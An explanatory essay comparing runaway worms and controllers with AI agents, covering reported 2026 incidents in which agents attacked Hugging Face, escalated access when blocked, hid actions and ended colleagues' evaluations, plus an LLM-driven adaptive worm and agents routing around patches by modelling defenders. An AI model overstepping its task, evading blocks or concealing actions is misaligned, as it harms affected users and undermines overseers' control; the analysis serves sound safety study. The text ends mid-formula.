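# Fixed Programs and Adaptive Agents: What Runaway Automation Shows About Reckless AI

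## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

Runaway automation is a program or controller that keeps doing damage after its operators want it to stop. Known cases go back decades and include worms that spread further across networks than their creators intended, trading programs that kept sending ruinous orders, and automatic controllers that acted on false readings while their operators struggled to overrule them. People eventually stopped the automation in nearly every case. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, have now begun to do damage too. Writers on AI risk look to the older cases for guidance but disagree about what lessons to draw from them.

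Both sides have cited the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program that crippled thousands of computers in November 1988. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recalls that administrators who barely knew each other improvised a defence overnight, and that the shock led to the founding of a computer emergency response team. On this view, society should expect, and even welcome, accidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentary adds that a working network of response teams took nearly two decades to build, and that nobody has two decades now. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, starts from the same worm but finds today's generation "rather more problematic", because AI models can search and recombine what people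 know about networks and security, then act on it with something like discretion. He grants that the harm to Hugging Face was limited, but worries that the same capability will soon be cheap.

### Worms, patches, controllers and agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. It typically enters through a flaw in the target's software, then uses that machine to look for the next one. A patch is a change to software that closes such a flaw. More loosely, the word also means any fix meant to block a program's route. A worm that can exploit only one flaw cannot enter a machine where that flaw is patched, so it runs out of targets as owners install the patch. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, give WannaCry as an example of a worm that patching can halt, because it exploited flaws its makers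 had chosen beforehand.

An automatic controller reads a measurement, applies a rule and issues a command. A thermostat does this with temperature, and a simple trading program does much the same with prices and orders. Worms and controllers of this sort have a fixed repertoire, which is the set of actions and responses that programmers wrote into them before release. A fixed repertoire can be large, but the program can't add to it. For example, a worm with five methods of breaking in could try each in turn, but it couldn't develop another once defenders had blocked all five.

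An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text, including computer code. A person describes the task in ordinary words. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This can go on for many hours, and nobody writes the sequence of commands in advance.

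*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways agents fail their users, finds that greater autonomy leaves users fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect. The paper describes control as shifting towards rules the user sets before the run, or towards stopping the system once the unwanted behaviour has begun. Both are forms of containment, which means limiting a program to the machines and actions it was meant to have, or restoring that limit after it is lost.

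The line between a fixed program and an agent is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reserves "agentic planning" for systems that have objectives and use some model of how the world works to choose and carry out plans that serve them. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets this definition, but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith also compares a hand that jerks back from a hot stove with a person who plans a trip, but concedes that all complex thought consists of many simple "if-then" steps. The difference is therefore a matter of degree, and a given system may fall somewhere in the middle.

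### Reckless agents and power-seeking agents

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass. A test is a small program that checks whether a larger one works, and this one fails because a shared disk is full. The agent deletes several folders belonging to other people in the office, only because they take up space. The test passes, and the agent reports success and stops. It has gained no lasting access to anything. It would have stopped halfway if someone had told it to, and it would do nothing to prevent the company from erasing it that evening.

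A reckless agent is an AI agent that causes harm in pursuit of its task because it ignores or gives too little weight to limits and side effects, without aiming at power. A power-seeking agent tries to gain or keep resources and control, including by resisting shutdown. In a test, both might delete the same folders, but the power-seeking agent might then open an account for itself that the administrator does not know about, so that nobody could interrupt its later work. The damage in the first hour would be the same, but the agents would respond differently when somebody tried to intervene.

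A real incident closely resembles the invented case. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a researcher had asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation running on a server. The model ended all similar evaluations, including everyone else's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The system card uses "recklessness" for cases where a model appears to "ignore commonsensical or explicitly stated safety-related constraints", and notes that the word is not generally meant to imply anything about the model's inner reasoning. In September, in an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic defined the word as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". This later definition describes a disposition,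 which is harder to establish from the outside than the conduct described in April.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* offers terms that do not depend on motive. An agent can fail to follow a constraint that its user set before the run, or it can commit "task overreach" by acting on people or matters that the request did not cover. The deletion of a colleague's folders is task overreach, and if the programmer had written "touch only my files", it would also be a failure to follow a constraint.

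Reckless AI and power-seeking AI can do the same immediate damage, but Carlsmith separates them because ordinary technological damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Computer viruses come closer to such an agent, he notes, but still lack the relevant agency and intelligence. He argues that AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm but will not fight to keep what power they have, so he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

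A reckless agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. Like the contamination, it has no aim of staying switched on. But it works around obstacles to its task, and a defender's block may be one of them.

There may also be no sharp line between the two kinds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) distinguishes a willingness to misbehave to finish a difficult task, which the company had observed in Mythos Preview, from dangerous coherent goals, which it did not believe the model had. It discusses power-seeking as a means to other ends separately, and accepts that training which rewards long-range planning could in theory produce it, even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. The model's system card records rare cases in which early versions hid what they had done. Such concealment can be only a way to finish a task, but an overseer who sees only the concealment can't easily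 tell whether it is.

Not everyone accepts that power-seeking agents are likely, either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an argument that we should expect developers to deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals differ from those people intended, and that these agents will pursue goals that would permanently disempower humanity. The paper grants that some misalignment is unsurprising, and gives the example of an agent that collected keys but ignored the chests they were supposed to open. It argues that the claim needing support is that developers will deploy agents with dramatic misalignment, of the kind that leads to catastrophe. The case of the deleted folders does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

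### Three capacities that fixed programs lacked

AI agents differ from the old programs mainly in their ability to replan, work around a patch, and model the defender. Writers tend to use words like "adaptive" for all three abilities without distinguishing them.

Replanning means choosing a new sequence of actions during a run, after an earlier sequence has failed. The agent with the full disk replans if it mistypes a command, reads the error message and tries something else, even if no defender is involved.

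Routing around a patch means reaching the same goal by another method after defenders have blocked the first. Suppose an administrator notices the missing folders and removes the agent's permission to delete files. If the agent then frees space by overwriting the files with empty ones, it has routed around the patch. An agent can do this only if another method exists and it can find and use that method.

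A defender model is an agent's set of beliefs about what the people or systems overseeing or opposing it will check and do. The agent would be using one if it chose to overwrite the files because it expected the administrator to search the logs for deletions.

A system can have one of these capacities without the others. AlphaGo chooses new moves when its opponent spoils a plan, but as Carlsmith points out, its models are limited to the Go board, so it has no beliefs about the people who could unplug it. The worm with five methods of entry can get past a patch to its main method without replanning, because its author included the alternatives. An agent may also get past a block without a model of the defender, because it treats the block as another error message. A fixed program can also contain its author's predictions about defenders in place of a model of its own. The Morris worm erased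 its tracks because its author had anticipated defenders, but it could not revise his predictions when they did something he had not expected.

Current models have these capacities unevenly. The system card for Mythos Preview records that during training the model sometimes escalated its access when blocked, and that it sometimes repeated a failed action hundreds of times even though the evidence showed the action could not succeed.

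None of the three requires an interest in power. A defender model is much narrower than what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which roughly means understanding, at a human level, what would follow from gaining or keeping power, for instance by resisting a shutdown, and using that understanding to make plans. A merely reckless agent could have a detailed model of one log file and one administrator.

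### The disanalogy argument

A disanalogy is a difference between two compared cases that may weaken or reverse conclusions drawn from one about the other. One argument is that such differences make worms and faulty controllers a poor guide to AI agents.

1. People eventually stopped nearly all the worms, trading programs and controllers that had run out of control.
2. They succeeded largely because those programs had a fixed repertoire. Once people understood what a program did, a patch, a disconnected cable or an off switch ended it, and the program had no new response.
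3. AI agents can, to some degree, replan, route around patches and form a defender model.
4. These capacities make the measures that worked on fixed programs less effective.
5. So the fact that people stopped the old programs is weak evidence that they will stop AI agents as easily.

The conclusion only removes one reason for reassurance. Someone could accept the whole argument and still believe, on other grounds, that agents are easy to contain.

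Much of the recent support for the premises about fixed repertoires and adaptable agents comes from Guan and colleagues, who built a worm that uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it encounters. Page (2026) reported the work for Live Science in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, and cautioned that not all experts see a reason to panic.

Whether adaptation defeats the old measures depends heavily on the measure and on where the model runs. A patch closes only one route, but cutting the network connection closes them all, at least for an agent that has not yet spread. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off from the internet as intended. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also cut off an agent's access to it. That would not stop the worm of Guan and colleagues, which runs freely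 downloadable models on the machines it has taken over.

### Understate, overstate, or inform in part

The precedents may understate the danger from reckless agents. Those programs could not respond to the people trying to stop them, and the same initial mistake by an agent that can respond might last longer and reach further. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described how this could happen in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. An AI system bending the rules to accomplish its goals could arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware, where its developer could no longer unplug it. His scenario starts with recklessness and ends with behavior that looks much like power-seeking.

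The opposite conclusion is that the precedents overstate the danger. A worm keeps spreading as long as it finds machines to enter, while a reckless agent is working on a task that will end. An agent can also respond to a reason to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model abandoned its attack when it identified its target as real, though it continued attacking in most of the reruns that researchers started from points in the same transcript. Some security specialists attribute the 2026 incidents mostly to bad engineering. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with extremely lax security. If he is right, ordinary precautions would have been enough to prevent the incidents.

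It is also possible that the precedents remain informative about some matters and not others. They may be a good guide to speed, slow human response and tight coupling, none of which has much to do with adaptation. Tight coupling is the engineers' term for systems whose parts depend on each other so closely that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. In 2024 a cybersecurity firm's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, though the update had no ability to plan. After the Hugging Face attack, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that organisations should ask whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast. The same advice would have suited computer worms in 1988. On this reading, the old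 cases would still be a poor guide to what an agent does after the first attempt to stop it.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theories of adaptive behaviour can provide principled reasons to put a thermostat, a worm and an AI agent in different classes, but not a way to measure how much of a capacity any real system has.

Case reports of worms and controllers are evidence about why people managed to stop them. If defenders won mainly because the network was small, or because the right people happened to have each other's phone numbers, then the fixed repertoire explains too little of their success to support the disanalogy argument. Cases of malware that its writers kept revising are also useful, because defenders faced an opponent that did change course, although people did the replanning at human speed.

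Laboratory experiments let researchers put an obstacle in front of an agent and repeat the trial. Their weakness is that the setting is artificial. For example, Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but according to Anthropic's system card, such simulations lack many of the defensive tools found on real networks.

The incidents of 2026 involve real systems and real victims, but they are few, and the best-documented ones arose in tests for which the developers had switched off safeguards. The developers wrote many of the first accounts, and those accounts have changed. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and concluded that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.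 It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

The published debate offers more argument than data. It is mainly useful for showing which premise a writer rejects, since people may dismiss the disanalogy argument for different reasons. One reader may think that luck stopped the Morris worm, while another thinks that AI agents are easy to unplug.

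## Theories of what makes behaviour adaptive

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never pass round its edge, but Romeo will climb a wall built between him and Juliet or find another way to her. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident, whereas Romeo can keep changing his path to reach the same end. James took this choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind. Without an obstacle, however, both the filings and Romeo move in a straight line, and an observer can't tell the two kinds of behaviour apart.

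He also described a case that is harder to classify. Physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and its right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Some of them concluded that the spinal cord was acting for a purpose. But the cord may just contain both movements, with the left foot taking over when the irritation continues. A computer worm with five methods of entry would look just as resourceful when it turned to the second after the first failed.

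### Feedback and prediction

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour only by how an object's output relates to its input, without referring to the mind, so that the same categories would fit animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

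The essay classifies behaviour through a series of distinctions. Active behaviour draws on the object's own energy, which excludes a thrown stone. It is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final state. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final state to reach. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal corrects the movement while it is under way. A snake's strike is too fast to be corrected in this way. Feedback can also involve prediction. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows a source. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, which the essay calls second-order prediction.

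Feedback can also make a machine run out of control. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and overshoots. The light now gives it a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so it swings back too far, and each correction makes the next error larger. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass to their mouths.

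This scheme leaves out two things that are important for AI agents. The cat extrapolates the mouse's path, but a defender model would also have to cover what the mouse will do once it notices the cat. A thermostat and a cat both use feedback, but only the cat is likely to try something else when its usual response stops working.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, approached adaptive behaviour by counting responses. *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 11* (2019) reproduces the opening of the chapter in which he set out to measure regulation and show that it has an upper limit. A regulator is anything that keeps an important quantity where it should be despite disturbances.

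The reasoning, as *The Law of Requisite Variety* presents it, is short. If a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results, so at least one of them is wrong. To block every disturbance, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In symbols:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of distinct possibilities on a logarithmic scale. D is the set of disturbances, R the regulator's responses and E the outcomes that matter. K is buffering, such as a house's insulation, which reduces variety by a constant amount without any response. Eight possible disturbances have 3 bits of variety, and four responses have 2. Without buffering, at least 1 bit remains in the outcomes, so the system will end up in two or more states when its owner wanted only one.

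Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to both a worm and its defenders. If the worm is the regulator and its goal is to enter the next machine, patches are the disturbances. The worm's author fixed its variety of responses, V(R), on the day of release, so defenders can keep adding patches until none of those responses work. An AI agent that writes its own commands also has a limited variety of responses, but nobody listed them in advance.

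If the defenders are the regulators, they need another response for every new method of attack, so they will fall behind an opponent who can invent methods easily. Buffering avoids this problem. Cutting a network off from the internet counts as buffering, K, rather than as variety in the defenders' responses, V(R), because it works even against attacks that nobody has thought of.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a limited tautology and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss other ways to control a system. He has a point, because the law's inequality follows from counting, and counting responses doesn't measure how good they are. For example, a program that types random characters has enormous variety but will break into almost no computer systems.

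"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", a 1970 article by Roger Conant and Ashby, argues that a good regulator's responses must correspond to the structure of whatever it regulates. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits this claim in light of later work on information and dynamics. A designer can build in the correspondence, so a good regulator need not form beliefs of its own.

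### Two formal tests of agency

Recent researchers have tried to turn these ideas into tests. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain the same object mechanically or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They call a system a device if the better description is a table of reactions, and an agent if the better description is a goal. The comparison uses Bayes' rule:

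P(agent | h) = G(h) / (G(h) + D(h))

Here h is the record of the system's inputs and outputs. G(h) is the probability that a goal-seeking system would have produced those outputs from those inputs, averaged over many possible goals, and D(h) is the corresponding probability for devices. The two descriptions start out equally likely.

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was much more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. One that changed its target halfway looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that switch goals.

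*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that its method was tested only in small grids. A more basic objection, drawn from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is that the method considers only what a system actually did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent. Similarly, if every machine on a network has the same flaw, a worm's record there fits the goal of spreading very well, but defenders can't use that record to predict what the worm will do when it reaches a patched machine.

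Kenton and colleagues propose a counterfactual test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would follow a different rule if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up where it intended 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse can learn of the change, the chances of finding the cheese swap and the mouse goes left.

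To put the test in simplified symbols, let R be the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and M the way the world turns those actions into results. The expression do(M = m) means that an experimenter sets M to m, in a way the system can find out about, and holds everything else still. The system is an agent if

P(R | do(M = m)) ≠ P(R | do(M = m′)) for some m and m′,

and if this difference vanishes once the experimenter disconnects the system's actions from everything they affect. The mouse meets both conditions. Its rule changes when the cheese moves, but if its choices no longer made any difference to where it ended up, the position of the cheese would not affect them. The disconnection matters because it excludes systems that change for reasons unrelated to their effects.

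A further test separates ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer adjusts to the slipperiness of the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. In principle, investigators could run the same test on an AI agent that has opened an administrator's account for itself, by making the account useless for the agent's task. If the agent then stopped using the account, that would show the account was only a means, though it could still be harmful.

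Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available action, which real AI agents don't do. Another is that experimenters can set every relevant mechanism as they like, which is easier in a simulation than on a company's network.

### A thermostat, a worm, a chess program and an AI agent

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a thermostat, whose rule R is to switch on the heater when the room is too cold. The experimenter changes M so that the heater cools the room. The thermostat switches the heater on and the room gets colder. Its feedback still correctly registers that the room is too cold, so it never switches the heater off. The thermostat fails the test because R is the same under both versions of M.

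A worm with one method of entry sends a message that exploits a flaw. Under m the message opens the machine, but under m′ a patch has closed the flaw. The worm sends the same message in either case and then tries the next address, so it also fails the test. A worm with five methods will move on to the second, but it is still following the same rule of going through its list in order. An experimenter who defined R more narrowly, as the method the worm is currently using, could record a pass for any patch that left another listed method open. Even under that definition, the worm would fail if defenders had closed all five methods and left a sixth open, because it would never find the sixth.

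A conventional chess program searches ahead using a stored description of the rules. An opponent's surprising move changes the position but not M. To change M, the experimenter could let bishops jump over other pieces. If somebody edits the stored rules to match, the program will choose different moves with the same search procedure, so it passes. If nobody edits them, it keeps planning for ordinary bishops and loses, because it relies on a person to tell it that the rules have changed.

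The two formal accounts disagree about the Go program AlphaGo when it runs without its search. Part of the program is a network that can pick strong moves directly from the position on the board. Orseau and colleagues say this network strongly invites description as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a long list of numbers. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that a trained network that no longer learns is an agent.

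The AI agent deletes its colleagues' folders to make a test pass. Under m, the delete command frees space. Under m′, an administrator has removed the permission to delete, so the agent changes its method and overwrites the files instead. The experimenter then removes the failing test and tells the agent that nothing it does can affect the result. If the agent now behaves the same way whether or not it has permission to delete files, it had overwritten the files in order to pass the test.

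The agent would not pass the test for every obstacle. When the early version of Claude Mythos Preview repeated a failed action hundreds of times, it was failing in much the same way as the worm. Since the test compares probabilities, an experimenter could run the agent many times against each obstacle and record how often its behaviour changes.

### Fixed weights and human authors

The verdict on the AI agent is difficult to maintain because a language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, which ordinarily stay the same while the model runs. If a network with fixed weights is not an agent, then it seems that a language model can't be one either, and that only its training process qualifies.

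The adaptation happens in the model's working context, the text available to it at each step, which consists of the task, the commands so far and their results. When an error message enters the context, the same weights then produce a different command. R never changes if it is defined as the mapping from the whole context to the next command, but any earlier failure can change it if it is defined as the way the agent handles its current situation.

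*Discovering Agents* gives the second definition some support, since its mouse enters the grid many times and adapts its rule using only earlier rounds. Each command an AI agent runs could count as a round, and its context as the memory of previous rounds. But a worm that records which methods have failed would also meet this definition. The worm can cope with a narrower range of changes, because it can only switch to another method on its list, whereas a language model can sometimes deal with an obstacle that nobody listed. The AI agent's adaptation tends to be short-lived, because a new run starts with an empty context unless the agent has saved notes for it.

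How widely a system adapts can reveal what it has learned about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who treats patients with hidden diseases. By intervening on a disease and watching how the doctor's treatment changes, an experimenter can work out how the diseases are related and how common they are. In simulations, this method recovered the causal structure accurately even when the decision-maker was allowed to make some poor choices. Overseers might use a similar method to uncover an agent's model of its defenders. They could change one check at a time, let the agent find out, and watch which of its actions change.

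Classification is also harder because the result can depend on whether a system's maker is included. A thermostat fails the test on its own, but Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore pass together. A worm and its author also pass together if the author writes new versions to get around defenders' countermeasures, as the makers of Conficker did after its first release in November 2008. This does not make the code on any infected machine more adaptive.

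Unlike some other theories, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines an agent without considering who made it or how. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world.) A system can count as an agent if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the world that guide its choices. A drawback is that even a machine without outputs can have such an interpretation, in which its "actions" never affect anything outside it.

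For defenders, it matters who adapts and when. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes to the world that come before an agent settles on its rule from changes that come after, when it is too late to respond. A worm's author can work around a patch that appears before release. Copies already released follow a fixed rule, so they cannot adapt to a later patch until the author updates them, and defenders may be able to block the update channel. An AI agent chooses afresh at every command, so although a patch applied during its run comes too late to affect the previous command, the agent can respond to it in the next.

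### A graded scale of adaptivity

Range is a matter of degree, so a scale describes these systems better than a single line between fixed and adaptive.

| Type of behaviour | What happens when defenders close a route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | The system repeats the same action | A worm that exploits one flaw |
| Feedback | The system adjusts the amount or timing of the same action | A thermostat |
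| Stored alternatives | The system moves to another response on a list written before release | A worm with five methods of entry |
| Updates by an author | A person writes a new response and sends it to the program | Conficker |
| Replanning | The system composes a new sequence of actions during the run | An agent that overwrites files after losing permission to delete them |
| Defender model | The system picks a route by what it expects defenders to check, perhaps before they block anything | An agent that avoids deleting files because it expects a search of the logs |

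The order is only rough. A skilled human author may understand defenders far better than any current AI agent, although the agent can work without rest. Each type of behaviour also doesn't necessarily include the earlier ones, since an agent can hold accurate beliefs about an administrator and still be bad at recovering from errors. The same system can belong in different rows for different obstacles, so a claim that an agent "replans" is incomplete unless it specifies the obstacle.

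*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) takes a stricter position. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, each including those below it, and holds that genuine agency arises only in the highest.

### Objections to a sharp line

Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early draughts-playing program, argued against Wiener in 1960 that a machine can only carry out what people have put into it. This is true of a language model in the sense that its weights and input determine how likely each next word is. It is also consistent with the scale, which sorts systems by what they do after a block. Defenders can study a worm's list of methods in advance, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model. Samuel's argument still has some force because an agent's abilities are finite. If testers ever mapped them thoroughly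 enough, they could treat the agent as a very large fixed repertoire.

Another objection is that behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby showed that indefinitely many circuits can produce the same output, and described a mechanical and an electrical system that no number of tests could tell apart if their workings were hidden. An AI agent that finds a clever way past a block may have reasoned it out, or it may have reproduced a method from its training data. The scale can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters little to a defender dealing with that particular block. It matters when the agent meets an obstacle unlike any in its training data, so tests that use familiar obstacles will tend to overestimate how well agents can replan.

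*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises the most awkward objection to the scale by arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. The observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as meaningful adaptation. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that the results of their own test can depend on which variables the analyst includes. The 2026 paper on information processing replies that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

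The scale is clearly open to this objection. If the analyst counts a worm's author as part of the system, the worm moves from "stored alternatives" to "updates by an author", even though its code hasn't changed. The scale can only make the analyst state where the system's boundary is. That is often enough for containment, because defenders can draw the boundary around whatever they can disconnect. Whether anything inside can find another way out is then a factual question.

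Calling an AI agent "adaptive" may also overstate its abilities. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour, who include the ability to imagine hypothetical situations and to revise one's own learning in light of experience. An AI agent can replan without doing either, just by reading that a command has failed and writing a different one.

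## Case reports of worms and controllers that could not change course

In theory, a program with a fixed set of actions should fail once defenders create an obstacle that none of those actions can overcome. Investigators have documented seven cases between 1988 and 2019 well enough to check this: five worms, a trading program and a flight controller. The accounts below describe what was fixed in each program, what people did to stop it, and whether the program had any response.

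### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm at about 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes several break-in methods built into the program from the start. One sent 536 bytes to a directory service that had room for 512, and the excess put the worm's own instructions into the machine's memory. Another used a debugging option in the mail program sendmail that let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person. The worm also logged in as an ordinary user, either from a machine that the target trusted or with a password it had guessed. To guess passwords, it tried each user's account name forwards and backwards, then a list of 432 words it carried, then the machine's dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

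The worm could not add new methods of attack. Its attack on the directory service worked on VAX computers but only crashed the service on Sun machines, although Spafford says someone could have written a Sun version in hours. Logs at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts over twelve hours, even though none of the machines under attack was vulnerable.

Keith Bostic, a programmer at Berkeley, sent out a patch for sendmail just before 6 a.m. on 3 November. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected patched machines, merely by using the other methods on its list. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than twelve hours that the sendmail patch was not enough, but had not publicised this.

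Other measures worked however the worm got in. Every route ended with the worm using the target's own compiler to build itself, so Bostic also suggested renaming the compiler. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, call this drastic but effective in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. A gentler method was to create a directory named "sh" in the directory for temporary files, because the worm gave its program file that name. The commands that Spafford reproduces show that Morris had prepared for a name clash. The worm first tried to delete any file called "sh", and if one survived, it used a random name instead. But it checked only for ordinary files. A directory survived the deletion and the check missed it, so the worm tried to write itself to a name that was already taken, and failed.

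The worm did most of its harm by infecting the same machines repeatedly. A new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Spafford suggests that Morris may have done this to defeat defenders who ran a fake copy to make the real ones stop. Eichin and Rochlis also found that copies arriving within a few seconds of each other often failed to make contact, and that a copy that was set to quit went on guessing passwords first. As copies piled up, the queue of programs waiting to run on a machine at the University of Utah grew to about 100, when fewer than ten was normal. Eichin and Rochlis consider these flaws critical to the worm's eventual failure, because the overload made people notice it.

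The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess about one university. On the evening of 3 November, MIT staff told a television crew that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the university's 2,000 machines, which Eichin and Rochlis call "a pure guess". Reporters applied the same percentage to the 60,000 computers on the internet. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) explains that nobody made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It also cites a Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford puts the share infected below 5%, which would mean fewer than 3,000 machines.

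Morris had given the worm no mechanism to halt its spread. That night he phoned a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted three steps for stopping it, but the overloaded network delayed the message for more than a day. Most sites had removed the worm by the evening of 4 November. A few copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

### Code Red, 2001

Code Red entered web servers through a single flaw in Microsoft's server software. Its author had also fixed its schedule and target. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, then sent a flood of traffic to the White House website from the 20th to the 28th. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of machines in the same order, so most attempts reached computers that earlier copies had already infected or found immune. A second version, which gave each copy its own random list, appeared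 on 19 July 2001. CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that measures internet traffic, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours.

Code Red stored its target as a numeric address, the one the White House website was using when the worm's author wrote the program. Computers normally look up a site's current address from its name, but Code Red never did, so it could not find the site once the address changed. GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001) reports that the site moved from an address ending in 91 to one ending in 92. On the night of the attack, Ryan wrote in *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm*, a thread on a security mailing list, that the provider had blocked the old address and that the site was running normally.

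Moving the website did not fix the infected servers. The spread slowed on 20 July mainly because the worm was programmed to stop spreading on that date. Maiffret (2001), whose company had published the thread's original analysis, explained this to people puzzled by the lull and warned that the worm would start spreading again on the 1st of the next month, which it did. The fixed schedule had at least given owners twelve days' notice to install the patch.

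### Slammer, 2003

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, was 376 bytes long and fit in a single packet of data. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. It only sent copies of itself to random addresses, as fast as the infected machine and its connection allowed. It didn't wait for replies, so it could not detect whether an attempt had succeeded.

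*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that on 25 January 2003 the number of machines infected by Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Code Red's infections had doubled about every 37 minutes. If nothing had slowed either worm, one copy of Code Red would have become 359,000 in about eleven hours, and one copy of Slammer would have become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. A worm that stopped to work out an attack for each machine could not spread nearly as fast as Slammer.

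A program this simple is easy to model. At the start of an outbreak, each copy infects new machines at a rate of

K = s × N / 2³²

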